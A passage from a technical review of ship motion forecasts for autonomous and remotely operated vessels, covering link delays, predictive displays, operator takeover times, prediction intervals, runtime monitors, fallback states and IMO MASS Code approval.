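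- A stand-on ship is close to another that has not given way, and has to judge whether a turn will still work.
- A long or steep swell makes one of the usual turns dangerous, so the ship needs a different angle, a different speed or an earlier start.
- A ship meets another in a shallow or narrow channel, where it turns more widely than usual and has little room.

None of these avoidance studies compares the same encounters with and without a response forecast. A first comparison could run one planner twice in simulation, once with a fixed steering lag and IMO's general wave formulas, and once with a forecast for the particular ship. The simulated ship would have to differ somewhat from the model inside the forecast, as a real ship would. The comparison should include passing distances, the largest rolls, and how often the forecast made the ship turn earlier than it needed to, since those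 turns could confuse other crews.

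## Would response forecasts help a remote operator?

A forecast would probably help a remote operator most by giving earlier warnings and by showing how the ship will respond to an order. It would help less with communication delay, because the delay on a good link is now well under a second. Much of this is inference. Experiments have measured how people cope with several ships and with little time, but none isolates the effect of a forecast of the ship's own motion.

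### Where the seconds go

After something changes on the ship, there are several delays before the ship responds to an operator's order. The table gives an invented example for a ship travelling at 12 knots, or about 6 metres a second.

| Stage | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1 s | 6 m |
| Transmission to shore | 0.1 s | 0.6 m |
| Display | 0.1 s | 0.6 m |
| Understanding and decision | 20 s | 123 m |
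| Return transmission | 0.3 s | 2 m |
| Response of the ship | 30 s | 185 m |

The transmission times are close to those measured over 5G in a German harbour (Bokern, Piotrowski and Steidel, 2025, *Advancing Remote Control Capabilities for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*). The 20 seconds for understanding and decision are probably optimistic. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. The sensing and display times are assumptions, and the last row is the ship's lag in the Nomoto example.

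In total the ship moves about 320 metres, and the two transmissions account for less than 3 of them.

### Delays and dropouts

Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel (2025), in *FjordLink*, measured delays over four months on a research vessel in the Kiel Fjord. Its mast carried two 5G routers and a dish for Starlink, a network of satellites in low orbit. These are the results with the vessel under way:

| Link | Median round trip | Slowest 1% took longer than | Average upload speed |
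|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | 46 ms | 82 ms | 36 Mbit/s |
| 5G, standalone | 41 ms | 1,376 ms | 41 Mbit/s |
| 5G, supported by older 4G (LTE) equipment | 38 ms | 450 ms | 49 Mbit/s |

The 5G links were usually slightly faster but had much longer delays at their worst, and they deteriorated away from the coast. Starlink's delay jumped briefly when the dish switched satellites, typically every 15 seconds. Denizer and colleagues left the effect of weather for later work, so their results give little indication of how the link would perform in a gale, when an operator might need it most.

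Older satellite links have longer delays. In a case study of an uncrewed rocket-landing platform, Starlink reports a delay of 1 to 2 seconds on the previous system and 50 milliseconds on its own system. The rocket's vibrations also often cut the old link's video and data completely.

Bokern and colleagues tested a complete remote control system, including four cameras on their vessel. Commands took about 0.28 seconds over 5G and 0.63 seconds over LTE. Both times are within the 1-second limit in the guidelines they cite from Bureau Veritas, a classification society. The same guidelines allow 2.5 seconds for video. But over LTE, 15 to 24 per cent of the video packets never arrived, and the connection failed when a second control station joined. The signal was also weaker near cranes and dry docks.

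For collision avoidance, these dropouts seem more dangerous than the ordinary delay. *Estimating Critical Latency Affecting Ship’s Collision in Re-Mote Maneuvering of Autonomous Ships* simulated a 172-metre cargo ship and found that the delay that led to a collision averaged between 0.2 and 8.5 minutes, depending on the encounter. The shortest average, 12 seconds, is about 19 times the LTE command delay, but an outage could easily last longer.

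### Steering the predicted ship

A *predictive display* compensates for delay by drawing the ship where it will be when the operator's next command arrives. If the newest measurement is *a* seconds old and a command takes *b* seconds to reach the ship, the program has to predict the ship's motion *a + b* seconds beyond that measurement.

To do this, the program needs the ship's measured position, heading, speed and turn rate, and a model of how the ship responds. It also needs every command from the last *a + b* seconds, because the operator cannot yet see their effects. Each message should carry the time it was sent, taken from synchronised clocks. A program that assumed the usual 41-millisecond delay on the standalone 5G link would misplace the ship by about 8 metres when the delay rose to 1.4 seconds.

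Correcting for the delay is simple for a large ship. With a delay of 1.5 seconds each way, a ship making 12 knots moves about 19 metres during the round trip. The ship in the Nomoto example turns by less than a fifth of a degree in the first 3 seconds after a 20-degree rudder order, so a straight line is accurate enough to predict its track over that time. The operator needs more help with the next minute or two, when the turn develops. A longer predicted track, like the ship outlines that SAMMON draws for a navigator on board, would show the turn.

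The closest test of such a display was on a 40-foot survey vessel with the helmsmen on board. Sullivan, Ware and Plumlee (2006), in *Predictive Displays for Survey Vessels*, built a statistical model from recordings of the vessel's manoeuvres and used it to draw the vessel's predicted position and heading a short time ahead. Helmsmen steered to keep the predicted vessel on the planned path. Novice and experienced helmsmen steered a figure of eight, and with the display the novices followed it as accurately as the experienced group.

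This is good evidence that a forecast can help a person steer, since novices tend to turn too far while waiting for the boat to respond. It is weaker evidence about remote operators, because the helmsmen could feel the boat turn and an experienced navigator ashore may gain less than a novice. However, a forecast can show more on a ship that takes 30 seconds to respond.

Work on other machines suggests further uses. Løland, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2020), who studied predictive displays for remote operation in general, describe working with a delay as highly stressful and mentally demanding. For remotely operated cranes, Lindell proposed one display that shows the crane's predicted movement as if there were no delay, and another that shows which commands the crane is carrying out. The second display would suit a ship, because an operator who sees no response to a rudder order cannot tell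 whether the order was lost or the ship is just slow to respond.

A computer on the ship can also reduce the effect of delay by carrying out orders itself. In *Development of Telexistence on a Ship by Using Satellite Communication*, Sasaki and Okazaki compared remote steering with and without this help on a 50-metre training ship. An officer on the bridge spoke rudder orders over a satellite link to a helmsman in another room. The delay, including speech recognition, was about 1.5 seconds each way. Without the help, a 20-degree course change took 80 seconds and overshot by 2.8 degrees. When the computer carried out each order at once and checked it against the helmsman's steering afterwards, the turn took 60 seconds and overshot by 1 degree.

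The paper shows only one turn with each version, but the result makes sense. A single course change took four rudder orders, so a few seconds' delay on each added up. An operator who sends a new heading and leaves the steering to the autopilot avoids most of this problem, and would use a forecast to choose the heading.

### Calculate on board, send the result

The ship is the better place to calculate the forecast. Its computer has the latest motion and wave measurements, has a record of which commands have arrived, and can keep working when the link fails. Moving data also takes time, and in Yu and colleagues' roll forecaster, a 3-second transfer delay initially used up half of a 6-second forecast.

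The forecasts also take little data to send. A two-minute track with a position and an error estimate for each second contains 360 numbers, or about 12 kilobits. Sending a new track every second would use less than a thousandth of Starlink's average upload speed in the Kiel tests, while several high-resolution cameras could fill the link. The forecast could therefore still get through when the operator has to give up some of the video.

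An onshore copy of the ship model would still be useful for trying out manoeuvres, because the predicted track should move as soon as the operator moves the controls. The ship could send its latest coefficients to that copy and recalculate the chosen manoeuvre on board before starting it.

When the link fails, the operator has only the last picture and the last forecast. The wave-by-wave part of the forecast is out of date within a minute or two. The predicted track stays usable for longer, but only while the current and rudder orders match those used in the forecast. An unexpected current would gradually carry the ship off the predicted track, and an unexpected rudder order could put it hundreds of metres away within two minutes.

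The software might well give such an order when it loses contact and enters a fallback state. The ship could therefore send a second track with every forecast, showing where it would go if the link failed at that moment. The operator would then know which other ships to warn.

However, this would not restore the operator's control. MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, studied remote navigation on inland waterways and considers total loss of the connection a critical concern. It says a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless there is a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

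### How long does it take to take over?

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 navigators and gamers in a simulator, some of them with a decision support system. Participants watched one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes before a critical event, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with it. Each handled two events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the operator had to notice the problem.

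Participants performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. Navigators and gamers both had useful skills, but neither group was better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had little effect on performance, though even the longer period, half an hour, was much shorter than a normal watch.

The benefit from decision support suggests that forecasts might also help. But the experiment compared having a support system with having none, so it doesn't show what a predicted track or a roll warning would add. The groups were also small, because five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, with about one participant per combination.

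There is little other evidence on supervising several ships. In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, six participants supervised simulated unmanned cargo ships using a system based on an ordinary ship's bridge, and limits on their perception remained a prominent problem. Christensen and colleagues know of no published demonstration that one person can supervise several vessels acceptably well in realistic conditions.

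Operators who are away from the controls need minutes to take over. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge (*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*). On average, the mariners said they needed about 3 minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and a few said they needed as long as 10. In their most stressful cases, they had about 8 minutes before it would have been too late. The mariners gave these times from memory, and the 3 minutes include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would avoid.

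Parametric roll shows how much an earlier warning could help. In the earlier example, each roll is 37 per cent larger than the last and takes 24 seconds. If an alarm sounds at 10 degrees of roll, the ship reaches 20 degrees 53 seconds later. An operator who takes 20 seconds to respond would have 33 seconds left to turn the ship. In that time, a ship that steers like the one in the Nomoto example would change course by only 13 degrees. A warning based on the encounter period could come before the rolling started.

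Software could also give the operator more time by first putting the ship somewhere safe. Christensen and colleagues built a system that does this with a vision-language model, an AI that interprets images and text. The system draws short tracks over open water on a camera image, and the model chooses one or has the vessel hold position. The model can recognise hazards such as a burning boat or a flag that marks divers in the water. The team tested the system on 40 harbour scenes and in one run on the water, in which an operator then took over with a joystick.

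The faster models produced a result in under 10 seconds, during which a ship making 12 knots moves up to 62 metres. The system checks that each track stays on water, but it does not predict how the vessel would roll along that track. A larger ship in waves would also need the roll prediction.

### Forecasting the other ships

Control centres may also get forecasts of other ships' routes. *Supporting Remote Operation Centres for Unmanned Ships Through Machine Learning-Based Route Prediction* (Murray, Bellingmo and colleagues, 2023) presents a SINTEF system for this purpose. It predicts other ships' behaviour up to 50 minutes ahead in the waters around the ferry crossing between Horten and Moss in the Oslofjord. It does not predict how the operator's own ship will turn or roll.

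The method combines two standard techniques. Principal component analysis reduces each recorded track to a few numbers that capture most of its shape, and a nearest-neighbour search finds the past tracks most like a ship's current one. The method then bases its forecast on what those earlier ships did next. This should work well for a ferry on its usual route, but less well for a pleasure boat or a ship that has broken down.

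According to AI4Europe's *Maritime Route Prediction for Remote Control Centre Decision Support*, an operator could use predicted routes to find possible collisions and choose a departure time that avoids them. Waiting five minutes at the quay could save energy and spare the ship an avoiding manoeuvre. AI4Europe describes the accuracy as high but gives no error figures. These traffic forecasts help with decisions made half an hour ahead, so they complement forecasts of the ship's own response, which matters mostly in the last few minutes.

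### Too many alerts and a line that looks too certain

Even a fairly accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a ship faces dangerous rolling in one half-hour out of every 1,000, and a program catches 90 per cent of these cases but gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the safe half-hours. In 1,000 half-hours, it gives about 50 false alarms and one real one. An operator with three ships would get about seven false alarms a day and might soon start to ignore the alarms.

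Existing alarms have a mixed record. In the most stressful situations that ship masters described to Wróbel and colleagues, the bridge alarms were fully effective in 18 of 37 cases, while the handover from the officer on watch was fully effective in 27. An uncrewed ship has no officer to explain what happened, so the operator has to rely on the alarms and displays.

A predicted track carries a different risk, because a smooth line looks equally reliable along its whole length. In the Nomoto example, a 20 per cent error in the steering gain hardly matters at first but puts the ship 71 metres off its predicted track after two minutes. If the predicted track passes 50 metres from a shoal, the operator sees a safe turn, but an error that large could put the ship aground. A steady forecast can also be consistently wrong, as the physical model's forecasts for the Gunnerus were in the river current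 at Trondheim.

The display could show the ship's predicted position as a band that widens with time. The band would be a *prediction interval*, a range meant to contain the true position with a stated probability. It would have to reflect uncertainty about factors such as the current and the ship's loading, and the display should show how old the forecast's data are. But a band that fills the whole channel gives the operator little help in choosing a turn.

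An operator watching several ships also has limited attention for forecasts. A forecast display could work like the SEAMLESS screens, which show full details only when a ship needs help. The normal screen might show only the estimated minutes until each ship reaches a limit, and add the predicted track when that time becomes short.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of how autonomous ships can explain their decisions. It recommends displays that show the risk of collision on the chart, which COLREG rule the software is applying, and how robust its plan is. The operator should also see the reasons for a decision and the alternatives. With a response forecast, the display might show that the software rejected a 60-degree turn because the ship would roll too much on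 the new heading.

One proposal for preventing overload is a system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts how much it explains. Parts of it sound hard to use on an ordinary watch, since the measurements discussed include brain activity.

Some of the simpler ideas have had more testing. The doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* drew on observations and interviews with 11 navigators about the collision rules, developed a layered display with five, and measured its effects on performance in a controlled experiment with 34. The experiment tested how well people could supervise automation, so it does not show whether they would judge an uncertain motion forecast correctly.

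An experiment like the one by Veitch and colleagues could test whether forecasts help by giving only some operators a predicted track. Some runs should include a realistic forecast error, such as a wrong current, to see whether operators notice it before the ship gets too close to something.

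## How can a ship recognise a bad forecast and stay safe?

A ship can catch many bad forecasts by comparing them with what happens next. If it predicts a roll of 6 degrees ten seconds ahead, it can measure the actual roll ten seconds later, and a run of large errors shows that something has changed. This check is too slow for a danger that builds up within minutes, such as parametric roll. The ship therefore also needs simple alarms that don't use the forecast, and a fallback state it can reach without a forecast. Most tests of these methods have used simulations or machines other than ships.

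### How forecasts go wrong

Comparing a forecast with the sensor that feeds it can miss a sensor fault. If a roll sensor drifts by 2 degrees, the forecast drifts with it and the two still agree, so only a second sensor would show the error. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe other sources of error, such as worn mountings that make a sensor vibrate and software modules that assume different temperature scales.

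A new cargo changes how a ship responds to the same waves, and work on the hull can too. *Physics-guided Neural Network-based Shaft Power Prediction for Vessels* (2025) predicted the power a ship needs, not its motion, and found that neural networks did better than standard formulas for ships that had been in dry dock during the training period. Those networks had data on dry-docking, but a roll forecaster may have no input that reflects where the cargo sits.

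Seas unlike the training data are a common form of *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. *Predictive Beam Tracking for Sea-Air Communication under Wave-Induced Disturbances* (2026) simulated a radio link in seas with a wave period absent from the training data. As the waves grew from 0.5 to 3 metres, the link gradually slowed when it used a learned estimator, but its speed stayed nearly steady when it used a physical model.

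Learned models don't always fail in new seas. *Hybrid state-space and attention neural operators for nonlinear structural dynamics* (2026) tested a model of structural loads in 450 simulations with steeper waves or longer swell than it had trained on, and its average errors rose by less than half a percentage point. The control system and the range of wind speeds were the same as in training, whereas a ship that meets a new sea may also have a new cargo and heading.

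A ship's motion in crossing waves is difficult to predict from only a short stretch of past motion. Two swells with periods of 11 and 13 seconds, like those in the Golden Arrow trial, come in and out of step about every 72 seconds for a ship that is barely moving. The ship's rolling builds and fades over the same cycle. A program with a few seconds of data from the fading part may predict calm just before the rolling builds again.

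A forecast also fails when the ship does something that the plan did not include, such as turning to avoid another vessel.

Some of these failures occur while the ship is inside its operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues distinguish the domain that designers define from the part of it that a model has learned. Suppose a forecaster's ODD allows waves of up to 3 metres from any direction, but its training data contain only waves from the side. In 2-metre waves from ahead, the system can correctly report that it is within its ODD and still produce poor forecasts.

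### What a prediction interval promises

A program can attach an estimate of error to each forecast. Suppose it predicts that the ship will roll to 6 degrees ten seconds from now, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 3 to 9 degrees. Over 1,000 such forecasts, the true roll should fall inside the interval about 900 times. The share of forecasts for which it does is the *coverage*. If the coverage is only 80 per cent, the intervals are too narrow. A program is *calibrated* when its coverage matches the stated percentage at every level, including 80 and 95 per cent.

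A forecast interval can have high coverage and still be useless. For example, the true roll will almost always lie between −60 and 60 degrees. Average coverage can also be high when coverage in rough seas is poor. If 900 forecasts in moderate seas have 96 per cent coverage and 100 in rough seas have 36 per cent, overall coverage is still 90 per cent.

### A test on a 7-metre craft

In *Reliability-aware short-term roll prediction for unmanned surface vehicles*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested roll forecasts and their intervals on recordings from a 7-metre high-speed craft at sea. The craft rolls about once every two seconds, and the recordings have ten measurements a second. They trained the network on about 48 minutes in beam seas, with waves from the side. They then tested it on two recordings in oblique seas, one of about 11 minutes in seas about as rough as in the training recording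 and one of about 14 minutes in calmer seas.

The network receives the last two seconds of roll and predicts up to two seconds ahead. One part predicts the angle at each step. Another divides the range from −15 to 15 degrees into 40 bins and gives each bin a probability. To form an 80 per cent interval, the program adds up the bins' probabilities, starting with the most likely bin, until the total reaches 80 per cent. It then takes the lowest and highest angles among those bins.

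The correlation between predicted and actual roll was 0.96 for 1-second forecasts and 0.82 for 2-second ones, while the typical error rose from 1.1 to 2.2 degrees. So the forecasts became much worse within a single roll of the craft. On average, the intervals were well calibrated, and better than two existing methods that assume a particular shape for the errors:

| Stated level | Coverage, new method | Coverage, bell curve | Coverage, t-distribution |
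|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.5% | 68.6% | 63.6% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| 95% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 82.7% |

Coverage varied widely around these averages. At the 80 per cent level, its standard deviation was 24 percentage points, and since coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must sometimes have been far below 80 per cent. Li and colleagues don't say which recording they used to test the intervals, so it is unclear how reliable the intervals are in a new sea.

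The craft leaned 3.2 degrees to one side on average in the training data but only 2.2 and 0.5 degrees in the tests, which would mislead a network that had learned to expect the larger lean. One correction subtracts the average of the last two seconds, predicts the remaining swing, and adds back an estimate of the next average. This cut the typical error in the predicted angles by 13 per cent in the rougher test and 44 per cent in the calmer one, compared with the usual method of scaling the data by the training average and spread. The improvement over the best rival correction was only 2 to 3 per cent. Adjusting to recent data therefore seems to matter more than the choice of method for doing so.

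The main weakness for safety is that the confidence scale stops at 15 degrees. The largest roll in the recordings was 14.7 degrees, and Li and colleagues consider larger ones too rare to represent statistically. But because the network's probabilities are all assigned to bins within that scale, a roll of 20 degrees gets zero probability, even when the craft is already past 15. If a container ship with a lashing limit of 19 degrees used the same scale, its forecast intervals could never reach that limit. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecast based only on past roll may miss sudden peaks.

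The confidence score, which is the probability of the bin containing the predicted angle, could still help a ship discard poor forecasts. When the score fell below 0.4, the predictions were clearly inaccurate. The researchers chose that threshold to make their charts readable, so a ship would need its own threshold.

### Setting the interval from past errors

*Conformal prediction* can add intervals to any forecasting model, using a record of the model's past errors. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, describe the standard method. A ship could take 99 forecasts that played no part in training and sort their errors by size. For a 90 per cent interval, it picks the 90th smallest error, say 2.5 degrees, and adds and subtracts that from each new forecast. In general, the error to pick has the rank

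k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where n is the number of past errors and α the share of misses allowed.

This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds whatever the model and whatever the shape of the error distribution, provided the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The 90 per cent is an average over many possible sets of past errors. For any one set of 99 past errors, the true coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90 per cent.

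At sea, conditions often change enough to break this assumption. If the errors follow a bell curve and a rising sea doubles them, an interval that covered 90 per cent of outcomes in the calmer sea covers only about 59 per cent. The ship's own decisions can also break the assumption. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) describes this problem for robots among pedestrians, where a new plan changes how people move, so the old error ranges no longer hold. A turn changes a ship's rolling even more directly. Adaptive versions of the method adjust the intervals as new errors come in, but they widen them only after some forecasts have missed.

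Forecasts of a whole track need wider intervals than forecasts of a single moment. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) mentions the simplest approach, which divides the allowed chance of a miss equally among the steps. To be 90 per cent sure that a ship stays within the intervals at all 20 steps of a forecast, each step needs a 99.5 per cent interval. Another method gives narrower intervals by treating each track as one case and ranking the tracks by an error that combines all their steps.

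Rare extremes are even harder to cover. A 99.9 per cent interval needs the 100th smallest past error, so with only 99 errors the method returns an infinitely wide interval. It needs at least 999 errors, and readings a tenth of a second apart are too alike to count separately. Pasche and colleagues avoid this by fitting a curve to the largest errors and extending it beyond the data. In simulations and one-day-ahead flood forecasts, this gave better coverage than the standard method.

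Extending the curve makes sense if extreme errors follow the same pattern as large ones. Parametric roll has a different cause from ordinary rolling, so a record without it would give little basis for extending the curve to cover it. Simulated records may also be too short, which is why del Águila Ferrandis avoids precise claims about very rare rolls.

A planner can use the intervals directly to allow for ordinary errors. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) measures how far real tracks differ from predicted ones and tightens the planner's limits to match. If 95 per cent of a ship's two-minute forecasts are within 70 metres of its actual position, the planner could keep the predicted track an extra 70 metres from a shoal.

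### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A program can also look for unfamiliar behaviour before the forecast has visibly failed. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, built a detector from two neural networks. The first uses the last 60 seconds of a vessel's motion and commands to predict the next 60. The second, an autoencoder, compresses each predicted state into a few numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Because it was trained only on normal operation, it rebuilds unfamiliar states badly. The program raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is more than three standard deviations above its training average.

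The team tested this on five simulated vessels, adding a disturbance for two minutes at a time. The table shows the share of normal states that the detector would wrongly flag if its threshold were set to catch 95 per cent of the abnormal ones.

| Disturbance | Cargo ship, 160 m | Container ship, 175 m | Small vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in measured position | 8–17% | Not tested | 1–6% |
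| Excessive rudder, in a zigzag that normally uses 10° | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Excessive rudder, in a zigzag that normally uses 30° | 35% | 32% | 7% |
| Current raised from 0.5 to 0.65 m/s | Not tested | Not tested | Under 0.3% |

The detector was nearly perfect at detecting the stronger current, but that was the only change in sea conditions tested, and two of the three vessels in that test were underwater vehicles. For the two large ships, it could not reliably distinguish a rudder fault from a hard turn. A false-alarm rate of about a third would make it useless during the kind of manoeuvre a ship uses to avoid a collision.

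In the current test, comparing the first network's predictions with the vessel's actual behaviour worked just as well. This much simpler check can only be made once the outcome is known, but it needs no second network and is much easier to verify.

### A simple monitor beside a complex forecaster

Even a thoroughly tested learned system will meet some conditions that its tests did not cover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends a *runtime monitor*, a separate check that runs while the system is in use and restricts or replaces its output when that output looks unsafe. A common design is the Simplex architecture, described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). A complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks whether the machine is approaching a safety limit. If it gets too close, a switch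 hands control to a simple backup controller. Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small enough to check thoroughly.

*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a similar system for ships, in which a second processor monitors the main one and cuts its power if it stops sending data on time or issues a dangerous command. The second processor then uses simpler software to steer the ship to the nearest safe point and informs the control station.

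The backup has to differ from the main system. Copies of a system can share the same design faults, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors. Two copies of a roll forecaster with the same wrong GM would make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. More generally, under the IMO's MASS Code, protective measures should allow for events that affect several systems at once and should consist mainly of independent layers.

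A ship with a response forecast could have two such layers. While the forecast performs well, the ship may use a wider weather limit and choose its headings accordingly. When confidence drops, a lower fixed limit applies, and the ship uses a separate motion sensor and its own wave measurements to check whether it is within that limit. If conditions already exceed it, the ship enters a fallback state in which its course and speed are set without the forecast.

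The ship also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup keeps control permanently in the traditional design. Their version can return control to a neural controller and retrain it to be safer. Without the ability to switch back, a ship would have to finish its voyage in a fallback state after any false alarm, unless someone reset it.

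### A false alarm and a missed one

The invented cargo ship described earlier has an envelope that allows 3-metre waves with a working wave radar and 2-metre waves without one. The radar is working this time, but the ship may use the higher limit only while its monitor rates the forecast as reliable. Nobody is on the bridge. At 14:00 a 14-second swell is 1.5 metres high and rising by half a metre an hour. It comes from 45 degrees off the bow, and the ship is making 18 knots.

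Once a minute, the monitor checks whether the actual roll fell inside the 90 per cent interval of a forecast made ten seconds earlier. Every 20 minutes it counts the misses. Good forecasts should produce about two, and six or more trigger the alarm.

At 15:20 the waves are nearly 2.2 metres high, and the monitor counts six misses and raises a false alarm. If errors are independent, good forecasts miss six or more times in about 1.1 per cent of these periods. With 72 periods in a day, the monitor gives a false alarm on most days. The 2-metre limit now applies and the waves already exceed it, so the ship turns its bow into them, slows to 7 knots and wakes the officer. After two periods with few misses, it resumes its course at 16:00, having lost about 25 minutes.

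The designers could allow more misses before the alarm sounds, but the monitor would then be slower to detect a real problem. If the true coverage fell to 60 per cent, a monitor with a threshold of six misses would detect the drop within one period about 87 per cent of the time. A threshold of five would raise that to 95 per cent, but would produce about three false alarms a day.

At 16:30 the waves are 2.75 metres high. The loading data overstate GM by 44 per cent, so the software calculates a natural roll period of 20 seconds instead of the true 24. It treats the encounter period of 10.7 seconds as too close to half the calculated roll period and slows the ship to 10 knots. This lengthens the encounter period to 12 seconds, exactly half the true roll period.

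So far the ship has rolled only 2 degrees, the forecasts have been accurate, and the monitor has counted hardly any misses. With the 40 per cent variation in stability assumed earlier, the roll then grows to 20 degrees in about three minutes. The monitor makes only three checks in that time, so its count of misses cannot reach six.

A remote operator would probably miss this too. In a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, DNV GL (now DNV) examined a concept in which two operators supervised three ships. It found that when a ship does not detect its own failure, the operators get no cue and could notice only by watching the systems constantly, which DNV GL did not consider feasible.

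A simple alarm at 10 degrees of roll would again leave 53 seconds. If the software applied 20 degrees of rudder at once, a ship like the one in the Nomoto example would turn 28 degrees away from the waves in that time, barely enough to take the encounter period out of the dangerous range. A better check would estimate the natural roll period from the roll record and compare it with the period calculated from the loading data. This might have revealed the GM error hours earlier, before the swell was high enough to matter.

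### Why stopping may not be safe

Stopping is the obvious response to a doubtful forecast for many machines, but a ship that stops in heavy seas still has to cope with the waves. A small vessel in a calm harbour can usually hold its position with thrusters. Christensen and colleagues mention a robotics method that freezes the robot until a person takes over, but say that existing methods of this kind cannot be used directly at sea.

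A fallback state can cause the rolling it is meant to prevent. In the false alarm, the ship turned its bow into the swell and slowed to 7 knots, which made its encounter period 12 seconds, half its natural roll period. The swell in this example was still too low at 15:20 to start parametric rolling, but the same fallback state at 16:30 could have started it.

Choosing a better speed is difficult when GM is uncertain. If the designers know only that the natural roll period is between 20 and 24 seconds, the ship has to avoid every speed from about 3 to 22 knots in this head swell. Below 3 knots, little water flows past the rudder, so the wind and waves may push the ship side-on. The ZIM Kingston was drifting when it rolled to 36 degrees.

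The ship could instead run with the swell. At 10 knots, with the waves 45 degrees off the stern, the encounter period would be about 17 seconds, well outside the range for parametric roll. But the ship would have to turn across the waves to reach that heading, and waves from behind can reduce its stability. The waves were also coming from behind when the Maersk Essen lost its containers.

No single course and speed is safe in every sea. Under the MASS Code, a fallback state should be shown not to make the ship's condition worse. One way to do this would be to calculate several fallback courses and speeds in advance for different seas and loadings. The ship could then choose among them using its measured encounter and roll periods, without the forecast.

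A fallback state may also be unavailable when the ship needs it. NTNU's *Enhancing Autonomous Ship Safety Through Fallback State-Driven Mission Replanning*, a project proposal, suggests that a ship should revise its plan when it becomes less certain that it can reach a fallback state. If the only shelter in the example is three hours away, the ship has to turn back at 14:00 to arrive before the waves reach 3 metres. At 14:00 the waves are only 1.5 metres high and the roll forecast shows nothing unusual, so the ship has to base its decision on the weather forecast.

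## What evidence would justify relying on a forecast?

How much evidence a forecast needs depends on what happens when it is wrong. A roll forecast needs less testing if an officer on the bridge can check it against the sea outside than if it controls the rudder. Dangerous episodes are so rare that testing alone is unlikely to show that a forecast misses fewer than one in 10,000 of them, so the ship would also need protections that still work after a miss.

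### Advice, constraint or trigger

A ship could use the same roll forecast to advise a person, to limit what its avoidance planner can choose, or to start an action automatically. The table lists the harm each kind of failure could cause.

| Use | Wrong forecast | Late forecast | Missing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | The person chooses a heading on which the ship rolls heavily, or learns to ignore the advice | The person has already begun the turn | An officer aboard can still judge by feel, but an operator ashore has only the instruments |
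| Constraint on the avoidance planner | The planner picks a turn that starts heavy rolling, or rejects the only turn that would prevent a collision | The planner uses limits that applied to an earlier sea or heading | The planner needs a fixed table of limits, or it ignores the waves |
| Trigger for automatic action | The ship turns needlessly, perhaps towards another ship, or does nothing in real danger | The ship starts turning across the waves when it is already rolling | The ship depends on simpler alarms and its fallback state |

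Using a forecast as advice seems safest, but only if the person advised has another way of noticing the danger. Rødseth and colleagues use a response deadline to decide when an officer may leave the controls. If a roll forecast supplies that deadline, the forecast is more than advice, because leaving the bridge empty depends on it, even though a person makes the final decision.

A planner creates a different problem because it tends to choose headings for which the forecast underestimates the ship's motion. Suppose ten headings would all produce the same rolling, and the forecast for each has a typical error of 2 degrees. The planner picks the heading with the lowest predicted roll, and that prediction is on average about 3 degrees too low. Engineers would not see this in accuracy figures from ordinary voyages, so they need to test the planner and the forecast together.

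An automatic trigger needs the strongest evidence. Its developers have to show that it rarely misses a danger and that the action it starts is safe in the traffic and waves at the time.

### From a concept to a certificate

Suppose the owner of the hypothetical cargo ship wants a forecaster that warns of heavy rolling and then turns the ship automatically. The MASS Code's approval process has five steps, which may overlap.

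1. *Preliminary design.* The owner describes the ship and its intended use in a concept of operations (ConOps), the document on which the later steps are based, and makes a high-level risk assessment. The ConOps might state that the forecaster gives three minutes' warning before the ship rolls past 20 degrees.
2. *Preliminary approval.* A fuller risk assessment considers what happens if the warning fails. The owner also submits a verification and validation plan, which sets out how to test the system. It should cover unexpected inputs, bad timing, faults and fallback states.
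3. *Testing.* IMO recommends simulations or model tests before the full-scale test. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate for a limited period and area, and the ship should have extra protection during the trial, such as an officer on the bridge.
4. *Final approval.* The owner links each test report to an item in the plan and shows that the results meet the agreed criteria.
5. *Operation.* Surveyors inspect the system periodically. If a change alters the ConOps, the owner repeats the affected part of the risk assessment.

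By the end of the second step, the design should be clear enough for the owner and the flag state to set testable performance criteria, such as a minimum warning time or a maximum miss rate. The general criterion is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but that level is hard to determine for heavy rolling. Accident reports describe the ships that lost cargo but do not count the times an officer sensed trouble and turned away, so a miss rate for officers cannot be calculated from them.

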